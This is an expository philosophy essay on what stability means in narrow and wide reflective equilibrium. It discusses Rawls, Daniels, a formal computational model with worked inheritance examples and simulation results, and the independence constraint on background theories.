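# Stability in narrow and wide reflective equilibrium: what it requires and how to test for it

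## Reflective equilibrium and what "stable" can mean

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's moral judgments agree with the principles that are supposed to explain them, after the person has revised each in light of the other. Philosophers also use the name for the method of reaching that state, which is to work back and forth between cases and principles, changing whichever seems less secure. The political philosopher John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It has since become the dominant way of arguing in moral and political philosophy, and many people use it without mentioning it. Rawls saw from the start that the agreement between judgments and principles might not last once the person thought further.

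### A conflict and two ways out

Suppose Marta's neighbour dies and leaves a house to two daughters without saying how to divide it. The elder daughter gave up her job and nursed her mother for six years. The younger lives abroad and telephoned on Sundays. Marta thinks the elder daughter should get more than half. Then a friend asks what rule she would apply to families in general. Marta proposes that children should inherit equally, because that fits what she thinks about every other family she knows, but it conflicts with her judgment about this one.

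Marta's view about the house is a judgment, and her rule about inheritance is a principle. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats a judgment as a view the person actually has, and a principle as a candidate for representing her views, which she may accept or reject. The distinction is not between the particular and the general, since people hold judgments at every level of generality.

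Marta can amend the principle so that children inherit equally after the estate has compensated any of them for what they gave up for the parent. She then has to check what the amended principle implies in other cases, such as that of a son who turned down a university place to run the family shop. Or she can withdraw the judgment, perhaps because the nursing was a gift and paying for it out of the estate would turn it into a job. Either change restores agreement, but so far she has no basis for choosing between them. Harvard University's *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a seminar handout, lists three options: she could choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most reasonable to her, or make the change that really is most reasonable, whether or not it seems so.

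### From rules of inference to justice

Nelson Goodman described the procedure in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), before it was called reflective equilibrium, as a way to justify rules of inference. Norman Daniels summarises the idea in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. A rule is acceptable only if it is compatible with the particular inferences that people accept, and people should give up an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to abandon. For example, a gambler who has seen five reds in a row feels sure that black is due. This hunch conflicts with the rule that separate spins do not influence each other. The gambler should give up the hunch, because the rule accounts for many other inferences the gambler would never abandon.

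Critics of Goodman asked why agreement with practice should count in a rule's favour at all if practice needs correcting. Daniels replies, on Goodman's behalf, that rules have to be judged against more than raw practice. Logicians have worked out standards for good inference, partly by noticing which inferences people drop once they see an inconsistency, and those standards help to identify mistakes in practice.

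Rawls, citing Goodman, applied the procedure to ethics. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor. The principles they would choose must then match convictions that readers already hold. Some of these are very firm, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Rawls thinks people are much less sure how wealth and authority should be distributed, and the principles may offer guidance there. Where a principle and a conviction disagree, one can change either the description of the choice situation or the conviction, and Rawls assumes that going back and forth will eventually bring the two into agreement.

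He calls the result an equilibrium because principles and judgments at last coincide, and reflective because we know which principles our judgments conform to and what premises those principles rest on. But he adds that "this equilibrium is not necessarily stable." It could be upset by a second look at the conditions on the choice, or by a particular case that leads someone to change a judgment.

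### Which judgments count

Rawls starts from considered judgments, which are those a person makes with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to get the answer right. He sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. If Marta were the elder daughter, her view about the house would not count as a considered judgment, because she would have a stake in the answer.

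Rawls's first list, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), was stricter and set seven conditions. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict and have no personal stake in it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical examples. The judge must have looked carefully into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain. The verdict must not come from consciously applying an ethical principle, because verdicts that a principle produced are not an honest test of it. The judgment must also be "stable", by which Rawls meant that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and the rest cannot say, none of those verdicts counts.

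The Harvard handout partly keeps this condition, since its filter removes judgments that are not stable over time. Both sources use stability to decide which judgments a person starts from. Even if each of those judgments is stable, they may turn out to conflict when she looks for principles to account for them.

The filters are themselves open to dispute. People may recognize a gross wrong more accurately when outraged than when calm, as Harvard University's handout points out, and excluding judgments that would benefit the judge seems to bias the method against ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue their own interest. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, uses an example to challenge the demand for confidence. Two principles, P and Q, each yield a verdict on the same ten cases. Someone leans towards P's verdict in nine of them, without much confidence, and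 is completely sure of Q's verdict in the tenth. The filter leaves only the sure judgment, so Q wins, even though P does better in nine cases out of ten. Knight allows that the one firm conviction might still outweigh the rest, but thinks the person should settle that by reflection rather than have it settled beforehand. The objection has some force where stability is concerned, because removing wavering judgments can make an equilibrium look more stable than the person's full set of judgments is.

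### A state, a method and a theory of justification

"Reflective equilibrium" can name a state of someone's beliefs, a method for doing philosophy, or the theory that beliefs are justified when they are in that state. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, insists that Rawls used the term only for the state, which is stable only temporarily because further reflection can always change it. Most later writers also use the term for the method.

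Keeping these uses apart helps when discussing stability. A person can follow the method faithfully for years without reaching equilibrium, and the Harvard handout doesn't assume that anyone reaches a final state or that there is only one. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone who does reach equilibrium is justified in what she believes. Critics reject this further claim because the judgments she began with may come from accident, bias or superstition. Even defenders offer reflective equilibrium as an account of justification, not truth, so a view could be perfectly stable and still be wrong.

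### Narrow and wide

In the narrow version, the person considers only principles that already come close to her judgments and resolves the discrepancies. The result describes her moral outlook more or less as it was. Daniels defines narrow equilibrium as a pair of the considered judgments a given person accepts at a given time and a set of principles that systematises them economically.

In the wide version she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as theories about what a person is or what role morality has in a society. Her outlook may change a great deal or not at all. Daniels adds the background theories to his pair as a third member and requires that they have some support of their own.

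Even the narrow version can produce surprises. In Daniels's example, many people begin by thinking that rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone grows older, while people do not change race, so treating the old differently from the young need not make any person worse off than another if the policy applies over whole lifetimes. Some of them change their minds about age just by comparing cases.

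Marta would be in narrow equilibrium once her amended rule about inheritance fitted her judgments about the families she knows. To reach wide equilibrium, she would also have to consider seriously, among other things, the proposal that estates should go to whoever needs them most and some account of what grown children owe their parents. Rawls describes the ideal as considering every principle one might plausibly bring one's judgments into line with, together with every relevant philosophical argument. He doubts that anyone can reach this ideal, or even that "all" such principles and arguments is a well-defined idea. In his own book, he compares his principles with a few familiar rivals and claims only to move closer to the ideal.

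Rawls and Daniels may mean slightly different things by wide reflective equilibrium. Mikhail objects that Daniels changed the concept without saying so. In Mikhail's account, Rawls treats both narrow and wide equilibrium as part of the study of a person's actual moral sensibility, whereas Daniels treats wide equilibrium as a matter of how beliefs and theories support one another, with no particular tie to psychology. On Rawls's reading, whether an equilibrium would hold is at least partly an empirical question, since it depends on what people would accept if they heard the alternatives.

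### Four things "stable" may mean

Someone who calls Marta's equilibrium stable could have any of these claims in mind:

1. Her judgments and principles fit together now.
2. She is disinclined to revise them any further.
3. Her view would survive challenges she has not yet met.
4. She still holds the view at some later time.

Fit is a property of a set of beliefs at one moment, and formal models can state it exactly. It should not depend on which conflicts the person notices. The Harvard handout points out that if it did, she could reach equilibrium by reasoning badly or by not looking for conflicts.

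Disinclination to revise is a fact about the person. Daniels says that a person in the best equilibrium is "un-inclined to revise any further", since she finds her judgments, principles and theories more credible as a whole than any alternative. A person may be content with views that contradict each other because she has overlooked the contradiction, and she may still want to change principles that fit perfectly once she sees what they are, as Rawls remarked. Marta might discover that all her verdicts about families follow from a rule that rewards sacrifice, and not like that rule. Whether she is inclined to revise may also depend on where one asks her. David Lewis, in a passage that the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, denied that there is any real equilibrium while our official theories disagree with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room".

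"Stable under further reflection" should mean that a moral view would survive further challenges, where a challenge is a new case, argument, rival principle or fact that could lead the person to revise the view. In a 1974 lecture, Rawls set out a very demanding version of this standard, seeking the moral conception that "would survive the rational consideration of all feasible conceptions" and of all reasonable arguments for them. He added that nobody can actually carry this out. Michael DePaul, whose position Knight adopts, would add to the list of challenges, since he holds that experiences other than philosophical argument can properly change a moral view. Knight's example is a film about the daily lives of people very unlike the viewer. Including more kinds of challenge makes the claim of stability stronger but harder to support.

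In the same paragraph that describes the best equilibrium, Daniels warns that we need have no assurance that an equilibrium is stable, because new elements may arise in our thinking. So he evidently did not think that being disinclined to revise settles the matter. How strongly a person's present contentment with her view suggests that it will survive new challenges depends on what she has already faced. In a narrow equilibrium, she has considered only principles close to her own, so her contentment is little evidence of how she would respond to a very different rival. In a wide equilibrium, she has considered some serious rivals and kept or changed her view in response, so her contentment is better evidence, though only about challenges similar to those she has faced.

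Persistence is the easiest of the four to observe, and none of the others follows from it. A second neighbour, Paul, holds both of Marta's original views, that children should inherit equally and that the elder daughter should have had more. Ten years later he still holds both, because no friend has ever questioned him about them. The two views contradict each other, so there is no fit. For most of that time he has suspected that the rule about equal shares is too simple, and has meant to think it over, so he is not disinclined to revise. A single question from Marta's friend would make him give up one view or the other, so the pair would not survive a challenge.

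Losing a view does not show that it was unstable, either, because a view that would have withstood every argument can disappear through forgetting, illness or a change of company. Persistence becomes informative when something has challenged the view in the meantime, so an experiment that repeats a moral question has to keep track of what the person heard between the two times it was asked.

Writers on artificial intelligence use "reflectively stable" in a different sense. *Reflective stability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the term to an agent that, if it could build a successor or alter its own code, would build only a successor that thinks as it does in the relevant respect. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system would preserve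 it when able to modify itself. An agent that values only paperclips passes this test because it would build only more paperclip maximisers, even if it has never weighed paperclips against a rival aim. The test therefore does not establish whether a moral view would hold up against reasons its holder has not yet heard.

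## Checking a narrow equilibrium: when judgments and principles stop changing

Once Marta has amended her rule about inheritance and compared it with her views about other families, she needs a way to tell whether she has finished. Neither Goodman nor Rawls gives a rule for choosing the next change or for stopping. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives such rules in a formal model that a computer can run. The model is of narrow equilibrium because it contains judgments and principles but no separate background theories.

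### Sentences, judgments and theories

The model starts from a fixed pool of sentences about one topic, including the negation of each sentence. The modeller also fixes a list of the inferences that hold among the sentences, for example that a certain principle implies a certain verdict.

A person's judgments are the sentences in the pool that she accepts, and she may have no view about some of the others. She cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but she may accept a sentence that implies the negation of another she accepts. A theory is a set of sentences from the same pool that serve as principles. It must be fully consistent, and its content is everything in the pool that follows from it, including the principles themselves.

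Beisbart and colleagues try the model on seven sentences, s1 to s7, to which they give no meaning. Views about inheritance can have the same structure. Suppose Ines is thinking about these seven:

- s1: Children should always inherit equal shares.
- s2: Relatives should always inherit according to need.
- s3: The Adler children, whose needs nobody knows, should inherit equal shares.
- s4: The Berg sisters, one rich and one poor, should inherit equal shares.
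- s5: The Cohen twins, who are equally well off, should inherit equal shares.
- s6: The Duarte son, who cannot work, should inherit more than his well-paid sister.
- s7: Miss Evans, who had no children, should leave her house to her poorest cousin.

The rule of equal shares, s1, implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. The rule of need, s2, implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. The two rules therefore contradict each other on s4 and s6. The rule of need implies nothing about the Adlers, and the rule of equal shares implies nothing about Miss Evans.

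### Three measures and a total

Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of judgments C and theory T on three measures, each with a maximum of 1.

The first, account, measures how closely the judgments match the content of the theory. Let N be the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation once; here N is 7. For each of these, there is a penalty of 1 if the theory contradicts the person's judgment, 1 if she has a judgment and the theory implies nothing about it, and 0.3 if the theory implies something on which she has no view. This last penalty gives her a reason to accept what her principles imply. If D is the sum of the penalties, then

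A(C, T) = 1 − (D / N)²

Systematicity rewards a theory for having few principles and a lot of content. If |T| is the number of principles and |T̄| the number of sentences in the theory's content, then

S(T) = 1 − ((|T| − 1) / |T̄|)²

An empty theory scores 0. Any theory with just one principle scores 1, whether that principle settles one case or twenty. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) treat this as a shortcoming of the measure.

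Faithfulness measures how much of the person's starting point survives. Let C₀ be her initial judgments. There is a penalty of 1 for each initial judgment that she now denies or no longer holds, and none for judgments she has added. If D₀ is the sum of these penalties, then

F(C | C₀) = 1 − (D₀ / N)²

Faithfulness is included because the initial judgments may have some credibility of their own, and because a person who abandons too many of them may end up with a tidy theory of a different topic.

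The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

Z(C, T | C₀) = αA · A(C, T) + αS · S(T) + αF · F(C | C₀)

The three weights are at least zero and add up to 1. In the worked examples, account has a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10. The measures often conflict, because a theory can usually match more judgments if it has more principles. Baumberger and Brun make a similar point without numbers in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* (2020). They argue that a position in equilibrium must be both coherent and stable between a conservative pull from the initial judgments and a progressive pull from the person's epistemic goals. In the model, the weights determine where those pulls balance.

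Beisbart and colleagues leave open which weights are right. Reflective equilibrium itself may require particular weights, the weights may depend on the topic, or each person may be free to choose them. They point out that some old disputes about the method can't be settled until this question is answered. For example, Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and whether this is true in the model depends on how much weight faithfulness gets.

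### Two revisions, repeated

The person begins with her initial judgments and any theory at all. She then makes two kinds of revision in turn:

1. Keeping her judgments fixed, she adopts the theory that gives the highest Z.
2. Keeping that theory fixed, she adopts the set of judgments that gives the highest Z.

If her present theory or set of judgments ties for best, she keeps it. If several others tie for best instead, she picks one at random. She stops when a full round changes neither the theory nor the judgments. The resulting state is a fixed point of the procedure.

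The process always ends. Neither kind of revision can lower Z, because she can always keep things as they are. She also changes nothing when there is a tie, so every change she makes raises Z. She can therefore never return to a state she has left, because that state has a lower Z than her current one. A finite pool allows only finitely many combinations of judgments and theory, so she must eventually run out of improvements.

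This guarantee holds for any initial judgments, however foolish, and for any weights. Reaching a fixed point is therefore no evidence that someone started from sensible views.

### From five judgments to one rule

In Beisbart and colleagues' case C, the initial judgments are s3 to s7. Ines thinks that the Adlers, the Bergs and the Cohens should divide their estates equally, that the Duarte son should get more than his sister, and that Miss Evans's house should go to her poorest cousin. These judgments are consistent, but none implies another, and neither general rule covers them all.

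She could adopt all five judgments as her principles. Account would then be very high, at 0.993, but systematicity would be only 0.673 and Z would be 0.818. Both Z values and the figures in the table below come from applying the formulas to her views.

| Step | What changes | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She adopts s2 and s3 as principles | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.9705 |
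| 2 | She reverses her view of the Bergs | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | She drops s3 as a principle | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.9908 |
| 4 | She drops s3 as a judgment | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.9918 |
| 5 and 6 | Nothing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.9918 |

At step 1, the best theory combines the rule of need with a separate principle that the Adlers should share equally. Together they match every judgment except the one about the Bergs. The rule of equal shares combined with s7 would do equally well, so the choice between the two theories is random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the theory with the rule of need is chosen.

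At step 2, Ines brings her judgments into line with the theory. She gives up the view that the Berg sisters should inherit equally and accepts its negation, because a perfect match with the theory outweighs the loss of faithfulness. She also accepts the rule of need as a judgment and rejects the rule of equal shares. Her judgments now match the content of her theory, so she may seem to have finished.

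But at step 3 she finds that she can simplify the theory by dropping the separate principle about the Adlers. This raises systematicity by 1/49 and lowers account by 1/49, and she drops the principle because systematicity has the larger weight. She had the same option at step 1, but dropping the principle then would have lowered account by 0.086, which outweighed the same gain in systematicity. The loss would have been larger at step 1 because the formula for account squares the penalties, so an extra mismatch lowers account only slightly when the match is otherwise perfect, and much more when there are already mismatches.

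This leaves her judgment about the Adlers without a principle to explain it, and at step 4 she drops it. She now has no view on whether they should divide the estate equally. Although nothing she believed contradicted the judgment, she gave it up because it was the only one the rule of need did not explain and because removing it raised Z by about 0.001. Steps 5 and 6 then change nothing, so she has reached a fixed point.

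The margin is so small that the outcome is sensitive to the weights. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.10, and account 0.33 instead of 0.35, Ines would keep her judgment about the Adlers at step 4 and stop there, with one judgment that her theory does not explain.

The outcome also depends on whether the formulas square the penalties. Freivogel and Cacean point out that Beisbart and colleagues give no reason for squaring them, and they test a version of the model without squaring. In that version, Ines would drop the judgment about the Adlers under either set of weights. To find out whether her view about the Adlers is stable, someone would therefore have to defend a choice between the two formulas, and nobody has yet offered much of a defence of either.

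### Fixed points, global optima and full equilibrium

A fixed point may not be the best available state. At a fixed point, changing only the theory or only the judgments would not raise Z, but changing both together might. For example, someone whose judgments and principles all favour equal shares might do better with the rule of need and different judgments. She stays where she is because changing only the rule or only the judgments would make the two clash.

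A global optimum is a combination of judgments and theory that no other combination beats, given the initial judgments and the weights. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, compares the possible combinations to the squares of a chessboard, with a row for each set of judgments and a column for each theory. Someone looking for a global optimum surveys the whole board, while someone following the two revision rules sees only one row or column at a time. With seven sentences, the board has 2,186 rows and 1,163 columns, or more than 2.5 million squares, so a person who stops after a few rounds has seen only a small fraction of them.

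Even a global optimum may leave some judgments unexplained, because Z increases with simplicity and faithfulness as well as fit. Beisbart and colleagues therefore define a full equilibrium state as a global optimum in which the theory implies all of the person's judgments and nothing else in the pool. They also define a weaker equilibrium state, a global optimum in which the judgments and the theory need only be consistent.

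Ines's final state is a full equilibrium state under the original weights. With the slightly different weights, the state in which she keeps her view about the Adlers is still a global optimum, since no combination scores higher. Her views are also consistent. But it is not a full equilibrium state, because the rule of need does not imply her view about the Adlers.

### How often the process reaches the best state

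Beisbart and colleagues ran two sets of 500 simulations on the seven-sentence example. In the first, they kept the weights fixed and chose the initial judgments at random. The process ended at a global optimum in 95% of runs, and 75% of those optima were full equilibrium states. In the second, they used the initial judgments from their four worked examples and varied the weights at random. Of the fixed points, 88% were global optima, and 65% of those optima were full equilibrium states. Overall, about 71% of runs in the first set and 57% in the second ended in full equilibrium.

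They offer these results as a sign that the procedure tends to lead to good states, and in this example it does. But the example is unusually tidy, since each inference has a single premise and two rival principles together cover all the cases.

Freivogel and Cacean later tested the model much more broadly. They generated 200 random sets of inferences, some with two premises, over pools of six to nine sentences (not counting negations). They combined these with random initial judgments, 36 choices of weights and four versions of the model, for 576,000 set-ups in total. In the original version, 76% of the fixed points were global optima, but only 9% were full equilibrium states.

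The wider range of weights does not fully explain the difference from the earlier results. At the two settings closest to those in the worked examples, 57% and 66% of the fixed points were global optima, well below the 95% found in 2021. Full equilibrium states made up 31% and 15%. The high success rates of the first simulations therefore seem to be due in good part to the simple example.

The later study also found that, in the original version of the model, about 27% of the fixed points contained judgments that contradicted each other once one took the inferences into account. This can happen when faithfulness has a large weight, since resolving a contradiction means giving up an initial judgment. A person can thus reach a point where the rules recommend no further change but her views are still inconsistent, so her judgments and principles don't fit together.

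The original version of the process also missed some good states, reaching only 49% of the global optima from the initial judgments in each set-up. There may therefore be a better state that the person would never reach by revising her theory and judgments in turn.

All these figures assume that at each step the person considers every possible theory or every possible set of judgments. People don't reflect like this, and for larger topics a computer can't either. In the *Summary* of their report, Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem that uses 25 sentences. A full search would have to compare about 850 billion sets of judgments at every step.

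They therefore also tested a version in which the person can change her attitude to only one sentence at each step. In this version, just 33% of the fixed points were global optima, and the share fell as the pool grew. One likely reason is that some improvements depend on an argument with two premises, and changing one sentence at a time may not reveal them.

This version is closer to what Marta does when she amends one rule or withdraws one verdict. If she finds that no single change would improve her present views, a larger rearrangement might well do so. The pools in the study were small, and Freivogel and Cacean warn against extending the results to larger ones. Still, the direction of the results is discouraging for anyone who hopes to apply the model to a real moral debate.

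### More and less stable equilibria

A state either is a fixed point or isn't, but some equilibria might resist change better than others. *Modelling Reflective Equilibrium with Belief Revision Theory* (Freivogel, 2021) develops a way to compare them. It builds on an approach explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), in which logicians represent a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and study how she should add or remove sentences while keeping the set consistent.

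Freivogel starts from Olsson's *A Coherence Interpretation of Semi-Revision* (1997). In semi-revision, a person provisionally adds a new sentence to her beliefs and then restores consistency, possibly by discarding the new sentence. This is a natural way to represent a challenge to an equilibrium, since a challenge can fail. But Olsson's account has no way to compare the stability of different states. Freivogel adds a comparative notion of stability, uses it to describe both equilibrium states and the process of reaching them, and shows that the resulting operations satisfy standard conditions on rational belief change.

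The seven sentences about inheritance show why such a comparison is useful. Suppose Omar starts with only three judgments, as in case A of the paper by Beisbart and colleagues: the Adlers, the Bergs and the Cohens should each divide their estates equally. He adopts the rule of equal shares, which implies all three, and accepts its other implications. He keeps all three initial judgments, and Z is 1, so his state is a global optimum whatever the weights.

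Suppose he hears about the Duarte family and is inclined to think that the son who can't work should get more. If he adds this to his initial judgments and runs the process again with the original weights, he ends up with the rule of equal shares as before and rejects the new judgment, so his equilibrium survives the challenge. If he then comes to think that Miss Evans's house should go to her poorest cousin, and adds that too, he has the same five initial judgments as Ines. The two rules are now tied, and whether he keeps his own or moves to the rule of need is a matter of chance.

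Omar's equilibrium can withstand one contrary judgment but not reliably two. We could not have learned how much pressure it would take to move him just from knowing that he had reached a fixed point; we had to specify the new judgments and run the process again. In *Virtuously Circular*, Freivogel suggests that a theory with a wide scope might be more stable because it can absorb information that would otherwise upset it, but he does not develop the idea. It is plausible for Omar's first challenge, since his rule already implied an answer about the Duartes. The second challenge concerned Miss Evans, about whom his rule implied nothing.

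### What a narrow check leaves open

If Ines passes this kind of check, she knows she cannot raise her score by changing either her theory or her judgments while keeping the other fixed. This holds for the seven sentences she considered, the inferences among them and the weights she gave to account, systematicity and faithfulness. If a computer has searched every combination, she may also know she could not do better by changing both together. She could not have learned this just from feeling content with her views.

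The model counts every judgment the same, however strongly Ines holds it, so a conviction that slavery is wrong would weigh no more than a hunch about the Adlers. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say one could add a weight for each judgment, but they left weights out to keep the model simple. With weights, Ines might have kept her view about the Adlers at step 4, where the decision was very close.

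Even then, a further limitation would remain, concerning Rawls's remark that a person may want to change principles that fit her judgments perfectly. He also described a related case, quoted by Knight, in which someone finds a theory so appealing that she revises her judgments to suit it, although it does not fit them exactly. The model can represent this related case. Ines did something like it when she reversed her view about the Bergs for the sake of the rule of need.

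The model cannot represent the case of perfect fit, in which someone's judgments all follow from a principle but she still objects to it. At the end of the process, Ines's judgments are exactly those that follow from the rule of need. Suppose she now reads the rule by itself and dislikes it because it ignores what the dead person wanted. By the model's standard, she has no reason to change anything, because no sentence in the pool mentions the wishes of the dead and so her objection cannot lower her score. Someone would first have to add such a sentence and the inferences connecting it to the rule of need, and Ines would then have to start again.

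## Widening the test: rival principles and background theories

Ines disliked the rule of need because it ignores what the dead person wanted, an objection she could not have foreseen from her seven sentences. In a wide equilibrium, she would already have looked for such objections in rival principles, the arguments for them, and theories about other subjects.

### The narrow and the wide condition

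Rawls's 1974 standard for wide equilibrium requires a moral conception to survive every feasible rival and every reasonable argument. We can write a condition of the same form for narrow equilibrium. Under either condition, a person's view is stable if she would still hold it after carefully considering a certain set of challenges, but the two sets are very different.

| Kind of challenge | What her view must survive: narrow | What her view must survive: wide |
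|---|---|---|
| Rival principles | Those that already match her judgments, apart from small discrepancies | Every feasible moral conception |
| Arguments | Those that point out a conflict between her principles and her judgments | Every reasonable argument for any of these conceptions |
| Background theories | None | Every theory that bears on which principles to accept |

Marta's amended rule compensates children for their sacrifices before dividing the estate equally. Under the narrow condition, it has to survive awkward cases, such as the son who ran the family shop, and a rival rule that compensates only for lost wages. Under the wide condition, it also has to survive the proposal that nobody should inherit anything, on the grounds that a person's chances in life should not depend on who her parents are. This proposal conflicts with almost every judgment Marta has about families, so she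 would never find it by looking for principles that fit those judgments.

Any view that meets the wide condition also meets the narrow one, but not every view that meets the narrow condition meets the wide one. A view also has to survive the challenges in combination, because it may survive each one separately and still fail when they are combined. Omar's rule, for example, withstood one contrary judgment but not reliably two. If Marta accepts the case against inheritance, her old rule was unstable. She may still reach a wide equilibrium with her new view, which then has to meet the same condition.

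### Judgments, principles and theories

Daniels (1996), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, explains why he wanted more than judgments and principles. If a moral theory contains nothing else, its defenders have to treat either the judgments or the principles as specially trustworthy, and he finds neither choice attractive. Showing that the two fit together doesn't help much, because the judgments may only reflect class, self-interest or historical accident.

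He therefore adds background theories as a third set of beliefs, which must cohere with the other two. These theories need not be about morality. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, give the example of personal identity. Rawls assumes that people are separate in a way that prevents a benefit to one from making up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between people are metaphysically shallow, so a benefit to one can make up for a harm to another, much as a later benefit to me can make up for a harm to me now. His view supports utilitarian principles, which permit such trade-offs.

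Suppose someone holds Rawls's principles in narrow equilibrium, then reads Parfit and finds him convincing. Her judgments about taxes and schools have not changed, and her principles still fit them equally well. But she has lost a reason to prefer Rawls's principles to utilitarian ones, so she may now change her view.

According to the Harvard University handout, Rawls probably did not have this sort of challenge in mind. In the lecture that contains the wide condition, he argues that moral theory is largely independent of the problem of personal identity and of theories of knowledge and meaning. Daniels's version has nevertheless become the standard one, and it makes stability harder to achieve.

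Kauppinen and Hirvelä also imagine an inquirer, Oona, who compares two principles for how a just society distributes wealth. The first is that society should produce as much well-being as it can over time by moving resources from rich people to poor people. The other, closer to Rawls, is that people should have fair and equal access to social advantage and be able to keep what they deserve under rules that most benefit the worst off.

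Oona thinks that hard work deserves a reward. But she also thinks that determinism is true and that it rules out moral responsibility. If nobody is responsible for working hard, it is hard to see how anyone could deserve a reward for it, so her belief in determinism supports the well-being principle. She keeps the Rawlsian principle because she also believes that the truths of metaphysics lie beyond human reason, and so she trusts her moral judgments more than her opinion about free will.

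At this point, Oona's view about wealth depends on her low opinion of metaphysics, so a friend would weaken her case for the Rawlsian principle just by convincing her that people can find out whether determinism is true. Then she hears an argument that people can be entitled to things without deserving them. She restates her judgment and her principle in terms of entitlement, and determinism now threatens them much less. Considering more arguments can therefore make a position harder to upset, and someone who had avoided the subject of free will would have missed this chance to repair their position.

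### The independence constraint

Background theories add no support if they only repeat the person's judgments in another form. Daniels therefore requires them to favour her principles "on grounds to some degree independent of" how well the principles match her judgments. Without this independence constraint, he says, her principles would have no more support than in a narrow equilibrium.

Knight, who also wrote the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, gives an example there of someone who breaks the constraint. She holds four views:

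- J, a judgment: no one should be very badly off.
- P, a principle: justice requires that no one is very badly off.
- L, a theory called luck egalitarianism: no one should be badly off except through a genuine choice of their own.
- H, a theory called hard determinism: no one is responsible for their choices.

J supports P directly. L and H together also support P, because if nobody is responsible for any choice, nobody is badly off through a genuine choice. But if her only reason for believing H is J, both supports depend on J. If she withdrew J, she would have no reason to believe H, and L alone would not support P, since it allows people to become very badly off through their own choices.

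Suppose she meets a man who gambled away three fortunes, aware of the risk, and she begins to doubt J. If she had believed H because of evidence from neuroscience, L and H would still give her a reason to accept P, and perhaps to return to J. As things stand, her doubt about J leaves P with no support. Anyone who had counted two supports for P would have overestimated how stable it was.

Daniels's wording, as quoted in the Harvard University handout, may be too weak to exclude this case. It requires only that "interesting, nontrivial portions" of the judgments that constrain the principles be disjoint from those of the judgments that constrain the background theories. Suppose she accepts L because of a separate judgment, that a child born blind should not be poor for that reason. This judgment plays no part in her direct case for P, so she might satisfy Daniels's wording. But the argument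 from her theories to P depends on H as well as L, and H still rests on J. The stricter version in Knight's entry does exclude the case, because under it no judgment may support both the principles and the background theories.

According to the handout, it is hard to say what "constrain" means here. Principles in equilibrium should account for all of a person's considered judgments. In that sense every judgment constrains the principles, and none is left to support the theories independently. Alternatively, a judgment might constrain a theory only if the person once revised the theory because the two conflicted. Two people with identical beliefs could then differ in whether they met the constraint, because they had revised their beliefs differently. For judging stability, it seems better to ask what support a principle would keep if the person withdrew a given judgment, as in the example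 of J.

D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages an artificial manoeuvre. A person could leave out some of her judgments when she looks for a narrow equilibrium, then use them later to support her background theories and claim to have met the constraint. Knight replies that this would not work. A judgment that supports her principles counts as support for them whether or not she has used it yet, so she cannot also use it to support her background theories and would have to find support for them elsewhere.

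Knight's reply deals with the manoeuvre, but it assumes she has other judgments to draw on. Daniels argues that Rawls does, since his theories of the person and of the role of morality in society are more than redescriptions of the judgments that support his principles. Someone with few opinions beyond the topic may not be able to meet the constraint.

DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because a person who made up her background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the main worry is coincidence, not deliberate cheating. A principle may happen to fit all of someone's judgments, much as a scientific generalisation may fit every observation so far without being a law. Scientists can expose such a generalisation by checking it against connected theories, and Daniels wants to check moral principles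 in the same way.

DePaul answers that considering enough cases would also expose the coincidence. Suppose that in every family Marta knows, the eldest child did the nursing. A rule that gives the eldest more would fit all her judgments about these families. A single family in which the youngest did the nursing would expose the coincidence, and so would a theory of why nursing creates a claim on the estate. But more cases help only if her judgments about them are sound. If everyone around her has taught her to favour the eldest, she may do so in the new case as well, and then she needs the theory. Margaret Holmgren suggests that it may be best to use both checks, and that seems right.

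### When the facts change

New facts, like new theories, can upset an equilibrium. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, summarise an argument by Manuel Cordes that the fit between principles and judgments depends on empirical beliefs. To apply a principle to a case, a person needs beliefs about what happened in it. If those beliefs change, her principle may no longer fit her judgment about the case.

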